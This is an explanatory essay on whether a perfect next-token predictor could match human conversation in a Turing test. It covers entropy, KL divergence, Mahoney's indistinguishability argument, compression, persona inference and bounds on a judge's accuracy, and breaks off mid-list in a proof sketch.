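# Can Next-Token Prediction Match Human Conversation, and Would That Show Understanding?

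## What is next-token prediction, and what would it mean to match a human in conversation?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each thing that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text, repeating the exercise trillions of times on text from the internet and books. People dispute two claims about where this training can lead. The first is that a good enough predictor could hold a conversation that nobody could tell from a human's. The second is that such a predictor would understand what it was talking about. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, as several well-known philosophical arguments do. Both claims depend on the words "predict" and "match", which have exact meanings.

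### Tokens and probabilities

A language model predicts *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens. "Never" stays whole, while "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na". The usual way to choose the tokens, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, apply this to the string abcababc. Writing d for "ab" shortens it to dcddc, and writing e for "dc" shortens that to ede. Real vocabularies are far bigger. One of the models that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English* has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and each token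 in web text covers 4.79 characters on average.

A *next-token predictor* takes the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These are conditional probabilities. The probability of b given a, written P(b | a), is the share of cases with a in which b follows: P(ab) / P(a). Turn that around and P(ab) = P(a) × P(b | a). Applying the same step at every position gives the chain rule:

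$$P(t_1 t_2 \dots t_n) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1)\,P(t_3 \mid t_1 t_2)\cdots P(t_n \mid t_1 \dots t_{n-1})$$

Suppose each word is one token, one message in ten begins with "I", "like" comes next in 5 per cent of those, and "tea" comes next in 2 per cent of the messages that begin "I like". The chance that a message begins "I like tea" is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in ten thousand. A special token marks the end of a text and has a probability like any other token, so a next-token predictor implicitly assigns a probability to every complete text anyone could write, and this assignment is its *text distribution*.

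How much a predictor needs to know to do well varies greatly from one token to the next. In Williamson's first example, the opening of a 1909 children's book about algebra, a reader can only make reasonable guesses at the missing word. His second is a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry, where the missing token is the name of a point and a reader who has followed the previous page can be almost certain which. Williamson concludes that a system very good at this task "necessarily has some sort of understanding". This is the second of the two disputed claims, and the definitions so far don't settle it.

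### From predictor to speaker

A next-token predictor can generate text by *sampling*. The program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities from the longer text, and repeats until it draws the end token. By the chain rule, the chance of producing any given text equals its probability under the text distribution. In a conversation, the text so far is the transcript. The program adds the other person's messages as typed and samples only its own turns.

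Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did next-word prediction by hand in 1948. As Williamson recounts, he opened a random book at a random page, read until he found the word he had just written down, copied the word after it, and repeated the process with another book. The result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the whole is meaningless because the method looks back only one word. Looking back further by counting longer word sequences soon becomes unworkable. When Williamson was writing, Google found no page with the words "tickled an echidna", so a table of counts would give that phrase a probability of zero, even though it makes sense. Modern models avoid this problem with a *transformer*, a type of neural network that computes probabilities for new sequences from their resemblance to sequences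 in its training data.

### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Training needs a score for predictions. The standard one is *log loss*, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

Here q stands for the model's probabilities. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, three bits if it gave it 1/8, and infinite if it gave it zero.

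Let p be the true probabilities, the ones with which people really produce the next token. Even a predictor that used p itself would pay something, since people are not fully predictable. That unavoidable average cost is the *entropy* of p. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the extra cost of using q in place of p:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) \qquad\qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

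When we add the entropy and the KL divergence, the p(x) log p(x) terms cancel, leaving −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x), which is the model's expected log loss. The KL divergence D is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive number z, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing gives −D ≤ Σq(x) − Σp(x) ≤ 0 (in natural logarithms, which changes only the unit). D is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every outcome. Since the model can't change the entropy, its expected log loss is lowest only when its probabilities equal the true ones.

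Suppose a host asks "Tea or coffee?" and three guests in four answer "coffee". The entropy of the answer is 0.811 bits.

| Model's probability for "coffee" | Expected log loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.944 | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 1.672 | 0.861 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

The bottom row matters most for conversation. A program that always answers "coffee" has the best possible record at naming the most likely reply, but it imitates the guests badly, as asking it twenty times would show. Its log loss is infinite because it gives "tea" zero probability. A program that answers "tea" a quarter of the time, as the guests do, scores better.

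The same holds for whole texts. Baptista and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two text distributions is a sum over positions, where each term is the average divergence between the next-token probabilities at that position. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right after every opening that people actually produce. Dividing this total by the length of the text gives the model's *excess loss* per token. If the family of models includes the true probabilities, they minimize the loss, though training may not reach that minimum.

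In practice, nobody knows p. Trainers have only samples of human text, from which they can measure a model's total loss but not how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. A loss of three bits per token could come from a perfect model of a fairly unpredictable source or a mediocre model of a more predictable one.

### How predictable is English?

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tried to measure the entropy directly by having people predict text. The subject sees the text up to some point and guesses the next character, which is one of 26 letters or a space, until the guess is right. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject needed a single guess 79 times and more than five guesses only eight times. For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters each from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. He added a similar test in which the subject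 knew the preceding 100 letters, and the first guess was right 80 times in 100.

Shannon noted that the list of guess numbers (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on) holds the same information as the passage, because an exact copy of the guesser could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone. The entropy of English therefore cannot exceed the entropy of those numbers, which gave an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character. A second formula gave a lower bound of 0.6 bits from the same guesses. For comparison, each character would carry about 4.75 bits if all 27 were equally likely. The bounds are rough because the samples were small and the proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal guesser, which a human is not. Based on what he called "rough calculations", Shannon thought the lower-bound formula was loose enough to more than make up for the human guesser's imperfection.

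Language models can now replace the guesser, and they suit the purpose better because they give a probability for every candidate, not just a ranking. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token. A nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. At three to four characters per token, the loss is therefore between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range. This is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, because it includes any loss caused by the model's imperfect predictions.

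The true value lies below it, but how far below is unclear. Scheibner and colleagues had four smaller models predict web text and found that with 100 characters of context, their losses also fell within Shannon's bounds. But the losses kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, whereas Shannon had read his data as suggesting a plateau near 100. Poems were also markedly harder to predict than Wikipedia, so English has no single entropy. None of these figures comes from live conversation.

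### Turing's test

The idea of judging a machine by its conversation comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and the game becomes what is now called the *Turing test*, in which a judge must say which of two parties is the human.

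Besides this three-party form, Turing mentioned a two-party form without the second witness, which he compared to an oral examination that reveals whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that judges many times and sometimes faces a real man. Results from the two forms need different interpretations. In the three-party form, the judge can compare the machine with a human, and blind guessing is right half the time. A two-party result depends on how readily judges say "human". If they call the machine human in 60 per cent of conversations, it has fully matched real people if they also call real people human 60 per cent of the time, but it has clearly failed if they call real people human 90 per cent of the time.

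### Three standards of matching

Turing's forecasts show that the difficulty of matching a human in conversation depends heavily on the judge. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Two years later he said success with "no questions barred" was at least a hundred years away, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The two forecasts describe different feats, and "matching a human in conversation" can refer to at least three.

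*Fooling most people* means that ordinary judges, in a conversation of ordinary length, mostly fail to pick out the machine. Turing's standard is laxer, since it allows interrogators to be right up to 70 per cent of the time. Success depends on the judges as much as on the machine, and judges with more time or some training might do better.

*Fooling any feasible judge* means that no person or computer program with realistic limits on time and computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. Cryptographers hold random-number generators to this standard. It is much harder to meet than fooling human readers, because a program can detect patterns that readers would miss, such as a slight excess of one common word over thousands of messages.

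*Having an identical distribution* means that the machine gives every possible reply, after every possible conversation, exactly the probability that the human gives it. No judge, however powerful, could then tell the two apart. Turing came close to this idea in his paper. He noted that a digital computer could not predict the exact answers of a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine. But when asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would find the two machines very hard to tell apart. Mahoney uses the standard of identical distributions in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* to argue that a machine with the human probabilities would pass Turing's test.

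A machine with the same distribution of replies as a human is guaranteed to succeed against every feasible judge, but a machine can also succeed with a different distribution. For example, a machine could have exactly the human probabilities but draw its tokens with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches one secret 256-bit number into a long stream of digits that look random. The secret number determines all the machine's replies to a given set of questions. There are far fewer such numbers than long conversations a human might hold, so most of those conversations can never occur. The machine's distribution is therefore very different from the human one, but a judge would have to break the generator to exploit the difference, and no feasible judge can do that if the generator is good.

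### Base models and chat-tuned models

A *base model* has been trained only to lower its log loss on human text. Williamson describes one as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, about as likely to insult, lie or lapse into gibberish as the part of the internet it learned from. The products most people use are *chat-tuned models*, which are trained further to behave as assistants.

Baptista and colleagues set out the mathematics of that further training. Fine-tuning keeps the same loss but changes the text, usually to a much smaller collection of examples of the task, so the minimum moves to the distribution of those examples. Reinforcement learning changes the goal itself. The model now earns a reward r(x) for each text x, according to how well people would like it, and pays a penalty, with weight β, for its KL divergence from the model it started as. The best solution to that problem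 has a simple form:

$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Tuning multiplies each text's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. In the earlier example of the guests and their drinks, if the raters score "tea" two points above "coffee" and β is 1, the tuned model's share of "tea" rises from 25 per cent to 71. The human proportions would stay the same only if every text received the same reward, which would make the training pointless.

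The *indistinguishability argument* holds that no judge can tell a human from a predictor whose text distribution equals the human one. It concerns base models because they are trained to match that distribution. A chat-tuned model is trained to produce text that people approve of, which is not the same as text that people write. It may still deceive judges better in practice, since its makers can train or instruct it to play a person. A base model converses only if someone sets up a conversation for it to continue. Given the first lines of a chat log, it produces more of the log, in the style of the people who tend to write such logs.

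## How does the argument from perfect prediction to human conversation run?

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, has made the indistinguishability argument several times. An early form appears in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a one-page conference paper. In 2005 he gave what he called a "simple proof" in an online discussion of Jim Bowery's *The C-Prize* (2005), a proposal to pay whoever could compress a large body of text the most. The fullest version is in the rationale for his own compression benchmark. In steps, the argument runs:

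1. For every string of text s, there is a probability P(s) that people produce it in conversation.
2. After a dialogue q that ends in a question, a person gives the answer a with probability P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q).
3. A machine can compute P(s) for every string.
4. The machine can therefore compute P(a | q) for every possible answer and draw its own answer with those probabilities.
5. Its answers then have the same distribution as a person's.
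6. The judge sees only the text.
7. So the judge can do no better than guess.

The first two steps are true by definition, once we have settled whose conversations count. The argument depends mostly on the third. Mahoney concedes that nobody knows how to compute P(s) explicitly for natural language, but he adds that humans "must implicitly know" it because their speech and writing follow it. This doesn't follow from the definition, since the throws of a loaded die also follow a distribution and a die can't know anything. The argument requires only that people's replies have some distribution.

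The last step must hold for every possible judge. Let V(t) be the probability that a given judge says "human" after reading transcript t, and let P(t) now be the probability that this judge's conversation with a person produces t. The judge then calls a person human with probability ΣP(t)V(t), summed over all transcripts. The sum is the same for the machine, because it gives each reply with the same probability as the person does. In the three-party test, swapping the two witnesses doesn't change the probability of anything the judge might see, so the judge picks the right one exactly half the time.

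### A small example

Suppose that 4,000 of every billion conversations begin with "Did you sleep well?" and that people only ever give one of three replies. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Conversations per billion that begin with the question and this reply | P(a \| q) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, thanks." | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| "Not really." | 1,400 | 0.35 |
| "Like a log." | 600 | 0.15 |

For the answer "Not really.", P(qa) is 0.0000014 and P(q) is 0.000004. Dividing the first by the second gives the answer's probability given the question, 0.35. The division corrects for the rarity of the question, so the machine can handle uncommon questions too. But P(q) must be above zero, and a judge might well ask something that nobody has ever asked.

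Suppose the machine draws "Not really." and the judge asks "What kept you up?" The dialogue q now includes the first question, the first answer and the new question. Suppose also that 200 conversations per billion begin this way, and that the next reply is "The neighbours." in 110 of them, "The baby." in 88 and "Nothing, I slept well." in two. The machine then uses the probabilities 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. It almost never contradicts itself at this point because people almost never do.

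### Mahoney's two assumptions

Mahoney assumed that the judge and the human contestant share one language model, so both would give each possible answer to a question with the same probability. He also assumed that the judge can use this model when reading to notice unlikely replies. For example, someone who would sooner write "recognize speech" than "reckon eyes peach" should also find the second phrase odd when someone else writes it.

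In his view, dropping either assumption makes the machine's task easier. If people have different language models, the judge will expect some variation and may attribute the machine's oddities to that. If the judge doesn't notice when the machine gives a less likely answer than the judge would have given, the error doesn't count against the machine. In the 2005 discussion he admitted to "glossing over some assumptions" and defended them as reasonable approximations, since the machine only has to be close enough to fool the judge.

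With an exact match, neither assumption is needed. The sum ΣP(t)V(t) is the same for the person and the machine whatever V is, so the judge can have any language model or none. The assumptions matter when the match is inexact, and in that case Mahoney's claim is only partly right. He considers judges who are worse at spotting errors than his shared-model judge, but dropping the assumptions also allows better ones. A judge may use a program that counts words, or she may be the contestant's sister, who will soon detect a machine that answers like people in general.

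### Beating the human

The 1999 paper contains a stranger result. Mahoney writes L for the distribution of the human's replies, M for the machine's and J for the judge's idea of how a human replies. The judge's average surprise at replies drawn from a distribution Q is the cross-entropy

$$H_J(Q) = -\sum_x Q(x)\log_2 J(x)$$

and the judge takes the less surprising party for the human. The machine therefore wins when H_J(M) < H_J(L), that is, when its replies fit the judge's idea of a human better than the human's own replies do. One way for this to happen is that the judge has a poor idea of how people talk. But the machine can win even if the judge's idea is perfect, by always giving the most likely reply.

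In the sleep example, a person's answer surprises a judge with J = L by 1.44 bits on average, while a machine that always says "Yes, thanks." surprises the judge by only one bit. Half the time, the person also says "Yes, thanks." and the judge has to toss a coin. The other half, the person gives a rarer reply and the judge picks the machine as the human. So the machine passes for the human 75 per cent of the time on a single question, while an exact match would pass 50 per cent of the time.

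A judge can make better use of the same knowledge. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) treats the judge as a statistician who compares how probable the text is if a human wrote it with how probable it is if the machine did. If she knows that the machine always replies "Yes, thanks.", she can conclude that any other reply came from the person. She is right whenever the replies differ and half the time when they agree, so the machine now passes only 25 per cent of the time. If the machine matches the human probabilities exactly, she is right only 50 per cent of the time, because every possible text is as likely to come from the machine as from the person.

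So if judges pick a machine as the human more often than they pick real people, the machine has not matched human conversation in the strict sense. Its distribution of replies must differ from the human one in a way that happens to make those judges pick it more often.

### Why compression is the same problem

Mahoney concluded that text compression is a stricter test than Turing's game. A machine can win the game even if M differs from L, but it can compress human text as far as possible only if M = L. This is because a method called *arithmetic coding* turns any predictor into a compressor. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) describes the method as repeatedly narrowing an interval between 0 and 1. Suppose a sender wants to send the two replies "Not really." and "The baby." to a receiver who has the same predictor and already knows the questions.

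1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities of the first reply. "Yes, thanks." gets 0 to 0.5, "Not really." gets 0.5 to 0.85 and "Like a log." gets the rest.
2. The first reply was "Not really.", so the sender keeps 0.5 to 0.85 and divides that in proportion to the probabilities of the second reply. "The neighbours." gets 0.5 to 0.6925 and "The baby." gets 0.6925 to 0.8465.
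3. The sender transmits enough binary digits to pick out a number in the last interval. Here 1100 is enough, since 0.1100 in binary is 0.75.
4. The receiver makes the same divisions, sees which intervals contain 0.75, and reads off the two replies.

The width of the final interval is 0.35 × 0.44 = 0.154, the probability of the two replies together. A narrower interval takes more digits to specify, and the code for a text of probability P is at most −log₂ P + 2 bits long. The length of the compressed file is therefore the predictor's total log loss, apart from those two bits, which hardly matter in a long text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that compression quality depends almost entirely on prediction quality.

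People are good at prediction but can't compress text this way because, as Mahoney explains, the receiver must reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly. No two people agree on the probabilities, and one person's change from day to day, whereas computers can repeat a calculation exactly. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces the use of neural networks for text compression back to Schmidhuber and Heil, who in 1996 trained a small network to predict characters and used its probabilities to compress text.

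In 1999 the best program Mahoney tested compressed *Alice in Wonderland* to 1.86 bits per character, well above Shannon's upper bound of 1.3. He also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters within words, then words, then phrases. This keeps the information content the same but breaks the patterns of spelling, grammar and meaning in turn. He concluded that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning. Modern language models, at about one bit per character, have largely closed the gap he measured.

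### From compressor back to predictor

Mahoney's title for the relevant part of his rationale, "Text Compression is Equivalent to AI", suggests that a good compressor always yields a good predictor, as well as the reverse. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved that a good compressor does yield a good predictor if it preserves order, and they call such compressors *monotone*. If one text comes before another in alphabetical order, or in some other fixed order of tokens, its code must also come before the other's.

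If a predictor's distribution has a KL divergence of δ bits from the true one over a whole text, arithmetic coding efficiently converts the predictor into a monotone compressor that uses on average at most δ + 2 bits more than the entropy. Conversely, a monotone compressor that uses on average δ bits more than the entropy can be efficiently converted into a predictor with a divergence of at most δ bits.

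The second conversion works by decompressing random bits. If the code for a text is three bits long, one random string in eight starts with it, so the text comes out at least an eighth of the time. Texts with short codes therefore get high probabilities. To find the probability of the next token, the program must compute the share of random strings that decompress to texts starting with the transcript so far plus that token. In a monotone code these strings form one unbroken block, so the program can find both ends by binary search.

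An earlier method, by Delétang and colleagues, works with any compressor. It adds each candidate token to the text and measures how much longer the compressed file becomes. But files have a whole number of bits, so the method can only give tokens weights that are powers of two. If a source produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the method gets the probabilities wrong by a fixed amount at every token, and the errors add up over the text. In Mazor and colleagues' method, any inaccuracy counts only once per text.

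They also showed that the order of the text matters if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them. Suppose a source picks a random number n bits long, stretches it to 2n bits with a pseudorandom generator, and prints the long string followed by the original number. A compressor can compress this text perfectly by keeping only the original number and rebuilding the long string from it. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to predict the long string before seeing the number, and it can't feasibly tell that string from random bits. Its excess over the whole text is therefore nearly n bits or more.

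Like a predictor, a machine in conversation must choose each word before the rest of the conversation exists. A program that compresses finished transcripts very well could therefore be useless for producing one. Mahoney's equivalence still holds for the compressors he had in mind, because the best of them use arithmetic coding and so contain a predictor.

### One speaker or many?

Mahoney, in *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, defined P(x) as the probability of observing a text x "in human communication". This distribution covers everyone who writes, but the human in a Turing test is one person, so it may seem that a machine with these probabilities would talk like a mixture of many people.

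Some early chatbots contradicted themselves about who they were. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, trained a network on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It answered Los Angeles when asked where it lived, Madrid when asked in which city, and England when asked in which country. The researchers blamed choosing the most likely reply to each message, which gives "a consensus response" of all the people in the data.

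A predictor with the right probabilities would not do this, because it takes the earlier answers into account. Let π_k be the share of speaker k in the population and P_k(t) the probability that this speaker would give the replies in transcript t to the questions in it. The probability of the next reply is then

$$P(a \mid t) = \sum_k w_k(t)\,P_k(a \mid t), \qquad w_k(t) = \frac{\pi_k P_k(t)}{\sum_j \pi_j P_j(t)}$$

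where the weight w_k(t) is the probability that the speaker is k, given what they have said so far.

Suppose 60 per cent of a population live in London and 40 per cent in Madrid. The judge asks "When do you have dinner?" and the machine draws the reply "About nine.", which 10 per cent of the Londoners and 70 per cent of the Madrileños would give. The weight on Madrid rises from 40 per cent to 0.28 / (0.06 + 0.28), or 82 per cent. If the judge then asks which city the machine lives in, it says "Madrid" with 82 per cent probability. Once it has said so, the weight on London is zero, assuming nobody lies, and the machine will answer "Spain" if asked which country it lives in.

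When we multiply the probabilities of successive replies, the weights cancel and leave Σπ_k P_k(t). This is the probability of the transcript when we pick one person at random at the start and that person gives every reply. So a machine with the population's distribution matches a random member of the population, like the unknown human in a Turing test. To pass as a particular person to someone who knows them, the machine would need that person's own distribution.

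The weights settle faster when people talk more differently from one another. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, studied a mathematical model in which each document comes from one hidden source and the predictor has learned the overall distribution exactly. They proved that if the sources are different enough, the weight of every wrong source shrinks exponentially relative to the weight of the right one as examples accumulate. If two speakers have the same probability of giving each reply, their relative weights never change, but it makes no difference which of them the machine is imitating.

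Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote what. Of the articles it then generated, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the third, so the network had learned to distinguish the three kinds. Real text is harder, and Andreas also quotes a passage by a GPT-3 model in which the narrator says he never ate grilled cheese before his mother died, then recalls that she always made it for him as a child. Any coherent speaker would be unlikely to write that, so it's a failure of prediction.

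Knowing the speaker also improves prediction. When Li and colleagues gave their network a separate set of learned numbers for each Twitter user, its log loss fell by about 0.16 bits per token. The general reason, given in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), is that a person's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next. Training for low log loss thus rewards a model for working out who is talking.

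The opening text can also establish what kind of person is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant by giving it a dialogue to continue in which one party is helpful. In a Turing test, the opening would have to suggest the kind of person a judge would be questioning.

### What the argument proves

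Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out a difference between such a machine and a person that no transcript reveals. In the game of 20 questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers yes or no. A language model told to think of an object need not choose one. It can keep its answers consistent and name an object that fits them when the other player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object. A judge in a conversation can't do this, because they see only one reply to each question. The model could instead write an object in a hidden note at the start, and with the right probabilities its transcripts would be just as likely as before.

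Mahoney's argument proves that if a machine produces each possible reply, after every possible transcript, with the same probability as a random member of some population, then a judge who sees only the text can't tell the machine from such a person better than by guessing. The proof doesn't show that anyone can build this machine, or how well one with slightly wrong probabilities would do.

The proof also does not depend on how the machine arrives at its replies. Someone with a twenty-sided die can answer "Did you sleep well?" with exactly the probabilities in the example by saying "Yes, thanks." on a roll of 1 to 10, "Not really." on 11 to 17 and "Like a log." on 18 to 20. Bowery argued for his prize by claiming that anyone who can predict what people will say has "modeled their mental processes". The die is a counterexample for one question. No die would work for unlimited conversation,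 and any workable machine may have to model the people it imitates, but that claim needs a separate argument.

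## How good must an imperfect predictor be?

Every real predictor gets some probabilities slightly wrong. Whether this matters in a conversation depends on how much evidence the errors give the judge and how fast that evidence adds up. There are exact limits on what even an ideal judge could infer from that evidence.

### The best possible judge

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the judge reads a transcript of a conversation with a person or one with a machine. Let P(t) and Q(t) be the probabilities that the person and the machine produce transcript t. Whatever the judge's method, there is some set A of transcripts that she would call human. She is right with probability ½P(A) when the person wrote the transcript and ½(1 − Q(A)) when the machine did, which adds up to

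$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,[P(A) - Q(A)]$$

She does best if A contains exactly the transcripts that the person is more likely to produce than the machine. The gap P(A) − Q(A) is then as large as it can be. This largest gap is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|$$

The best possible judge is therefore right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

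In the earlier example, people answer "Did you sleep well?" with "Yes, thanks.", "Not really." or "Like a log." in the proportions 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. If a machine uses 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, it overuses the first reply by 0.10 and underuses the other two by 0.10 in total, so TV is 0.10. The best judge says "machine" when she hears "Yes, thanks." and "human" otherwise, and is right 55 per cent of the time.

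This judge knows both distributions exactly and has unlimited computing power, so no real judge can beat her. In Turing's three-party game she reads two transcripts, one from each source, which can at most double her advantage over guessing. Total variation (TV) also limits how much worse the machine's conversations can be. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that TV is the most by which the machine's average can fall below people's on any score from 0 to 1. If TV is 0.10, the machine's conversations can't average more than 0.10 below people's for coherence, wit or anything else that a reader can score from the text.

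### From excess loss to the judge's accuracy

Nobody can add up the differences over all possible transcripts. But *Pinsker's inequality* gives a limit on TV in terms of the KL divergence D, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

Here D is measured in nats over the whole conversation. Since KL divergence adds up over tokens, a machine with an excess loss of x nats per token has D = nx after it produces n tokens. Only the machine's tokens count, because the judge would respond to a given transcript the same way whoever she was talking to.

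The table shows this for 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words. The last column gives the best judge's actual accuracy in one simple case, where people choose each of two words equally often at every token and the machine slightly favours one of them.

| Excess loss per token (nats) | Total over 500 tokens | Limit on TV | Limit on judge's accuracy | Actual accuracy in the two-word case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
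| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.158 | 58% | 56% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 5 | none | none | 94% |

In the first row, the machine picks its more likely word 50.7 per cent of the time. Over 500 tokens, it uses that word 253.5 times on average, compared with 250 for a person, but chance typically moves the count by about 11. Counting these words is the judge's best strategy, but it barely helps her. In the last row, the machine picks its more likely word 57 per cent of the time, and the judge can usually identify it from the count. Pinsker's formula gives an upper bound of 1.58 for that row, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1.

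These limits are upper bounds, and the judge's true accuracy can be far lower. Suppose that people give a certain reply in one conversation in a million, and the machine never gives it but otherwise matches them. The machine's excess loss is infinite, but TV is only one in a million, so the judge can barely do better than guessing. A low excess loss therefore guarantees that a machine is hard to detect, but a machine with a high excess loss may be hard to detect too.

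The excess losses in the table are small compared with the total loss of current models. Llama-3.3-70B's loss on Reddit stories was about 25,000 times the excess loss in the first row. Because of the square root, halving the limit on the judge's advantage requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The excess loss must also be that low on the questions this judge asks, which matters a great deal if she chooses them to expose the machine.

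### A judge who keeps reading

A judge does not need to fix the length of the conversation in advance. Liu describes how an ideal judge would use a standard statistical method called a sequential probability ratio test. After each token, the judge works out how many times more probable that token was from a person than from the machine, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The judge stops when the total reaches ln 10 or −ln 10, which means odds of ten to one in favor of a person or the machine, respectively.

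If a person is writing, the total rises on average by the machine's excess loss at each token. If the machine is writing, it falls at about the same rate, as long as the two distributions are close. The number of tokens she needs is therefore roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\ln 10}{\text{excess loss per token}}$$

For the three values in the table, this gives about 23,000, 2,300 and 230 tokens before the judge reaches ten-to-one odds. At 0.0001 nats per token, the machine would produce around 17,000 words by that point. Halving the excess loss doubles the number of tokens.

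In the two-word case with an excess loss of 0.001, each token moves her total up or down by about 0.045, but the average change is only 0.001 per token. After 100 tokens, the trend has added up to 0.1, while chance has typically moved the total by 0.45 in either direction, so the early evidence often favors the wrong answer.

Human judges don't know these probabilities. Liu models them as ideal judges who extract only a fraction 1/s of the evidence in each token, and so need s times as many tokens. He estimates that s is between 5 and 14, using data from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. The estimate is rough because it uses a formula for GPT-4's excess loss and treats all the game's bots as GPT-4. He also quotes an earlier forecast whose median for s was 53. If s is 10, a human judge would need about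 23,000 tokens to distinguish a machine with an excess loss of 0.001 from a person.

### What training can guarantee

These limits depend on a model's excess loss, which trainers can't measure directly. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a guarantee that doesn't require measuring it. Roughly, if a slightly larger network could not predict noticeably better, no judge of limited size can tell short stretches of the current network's writing from its training text.

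The judge in the theorem is a *distinguisher*, a program that reads the start of a text and then the next k tokens, and outputs 1 or 0. Its *advantage* is how much more often it outputs 1 when the predictor wrote those k tokens than when they are the real continuation. Both the distinguisher and the predictor are recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. The theorem covers every distinguisher up to a chosen size and running time.

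The proof uses *boosting*, a way of turning any successful distinguisher into a better predictor:

1. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage α. For example, it might output 1 whenever a block of k tokens repeats a phrase, which happens in 30 per cent of the network's blocks and 10 per cent of human ones. Then α is 0.2.
2. Divide the text into separate blocks of k tokens. The first block can start at any of k positions, so choose the one for which the distinguisher does best.
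3. In each block, multiply the network's probability for every continuation that makes the distinguisher output 1 by e^(−α), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example the factor is 0.82, and the share of repetitive blocks falls from 30 per cent to 26.
4. The log loss has now fallen by at least α²/4k nats per token. That guarantees a drop of 0.01 nats per block in the example, where the actual drop is 0.036.
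5. A somewhat larger network can compute the corrected probabilities. It contains the old network, the distinguisher and some extra memory for trying out continuations.

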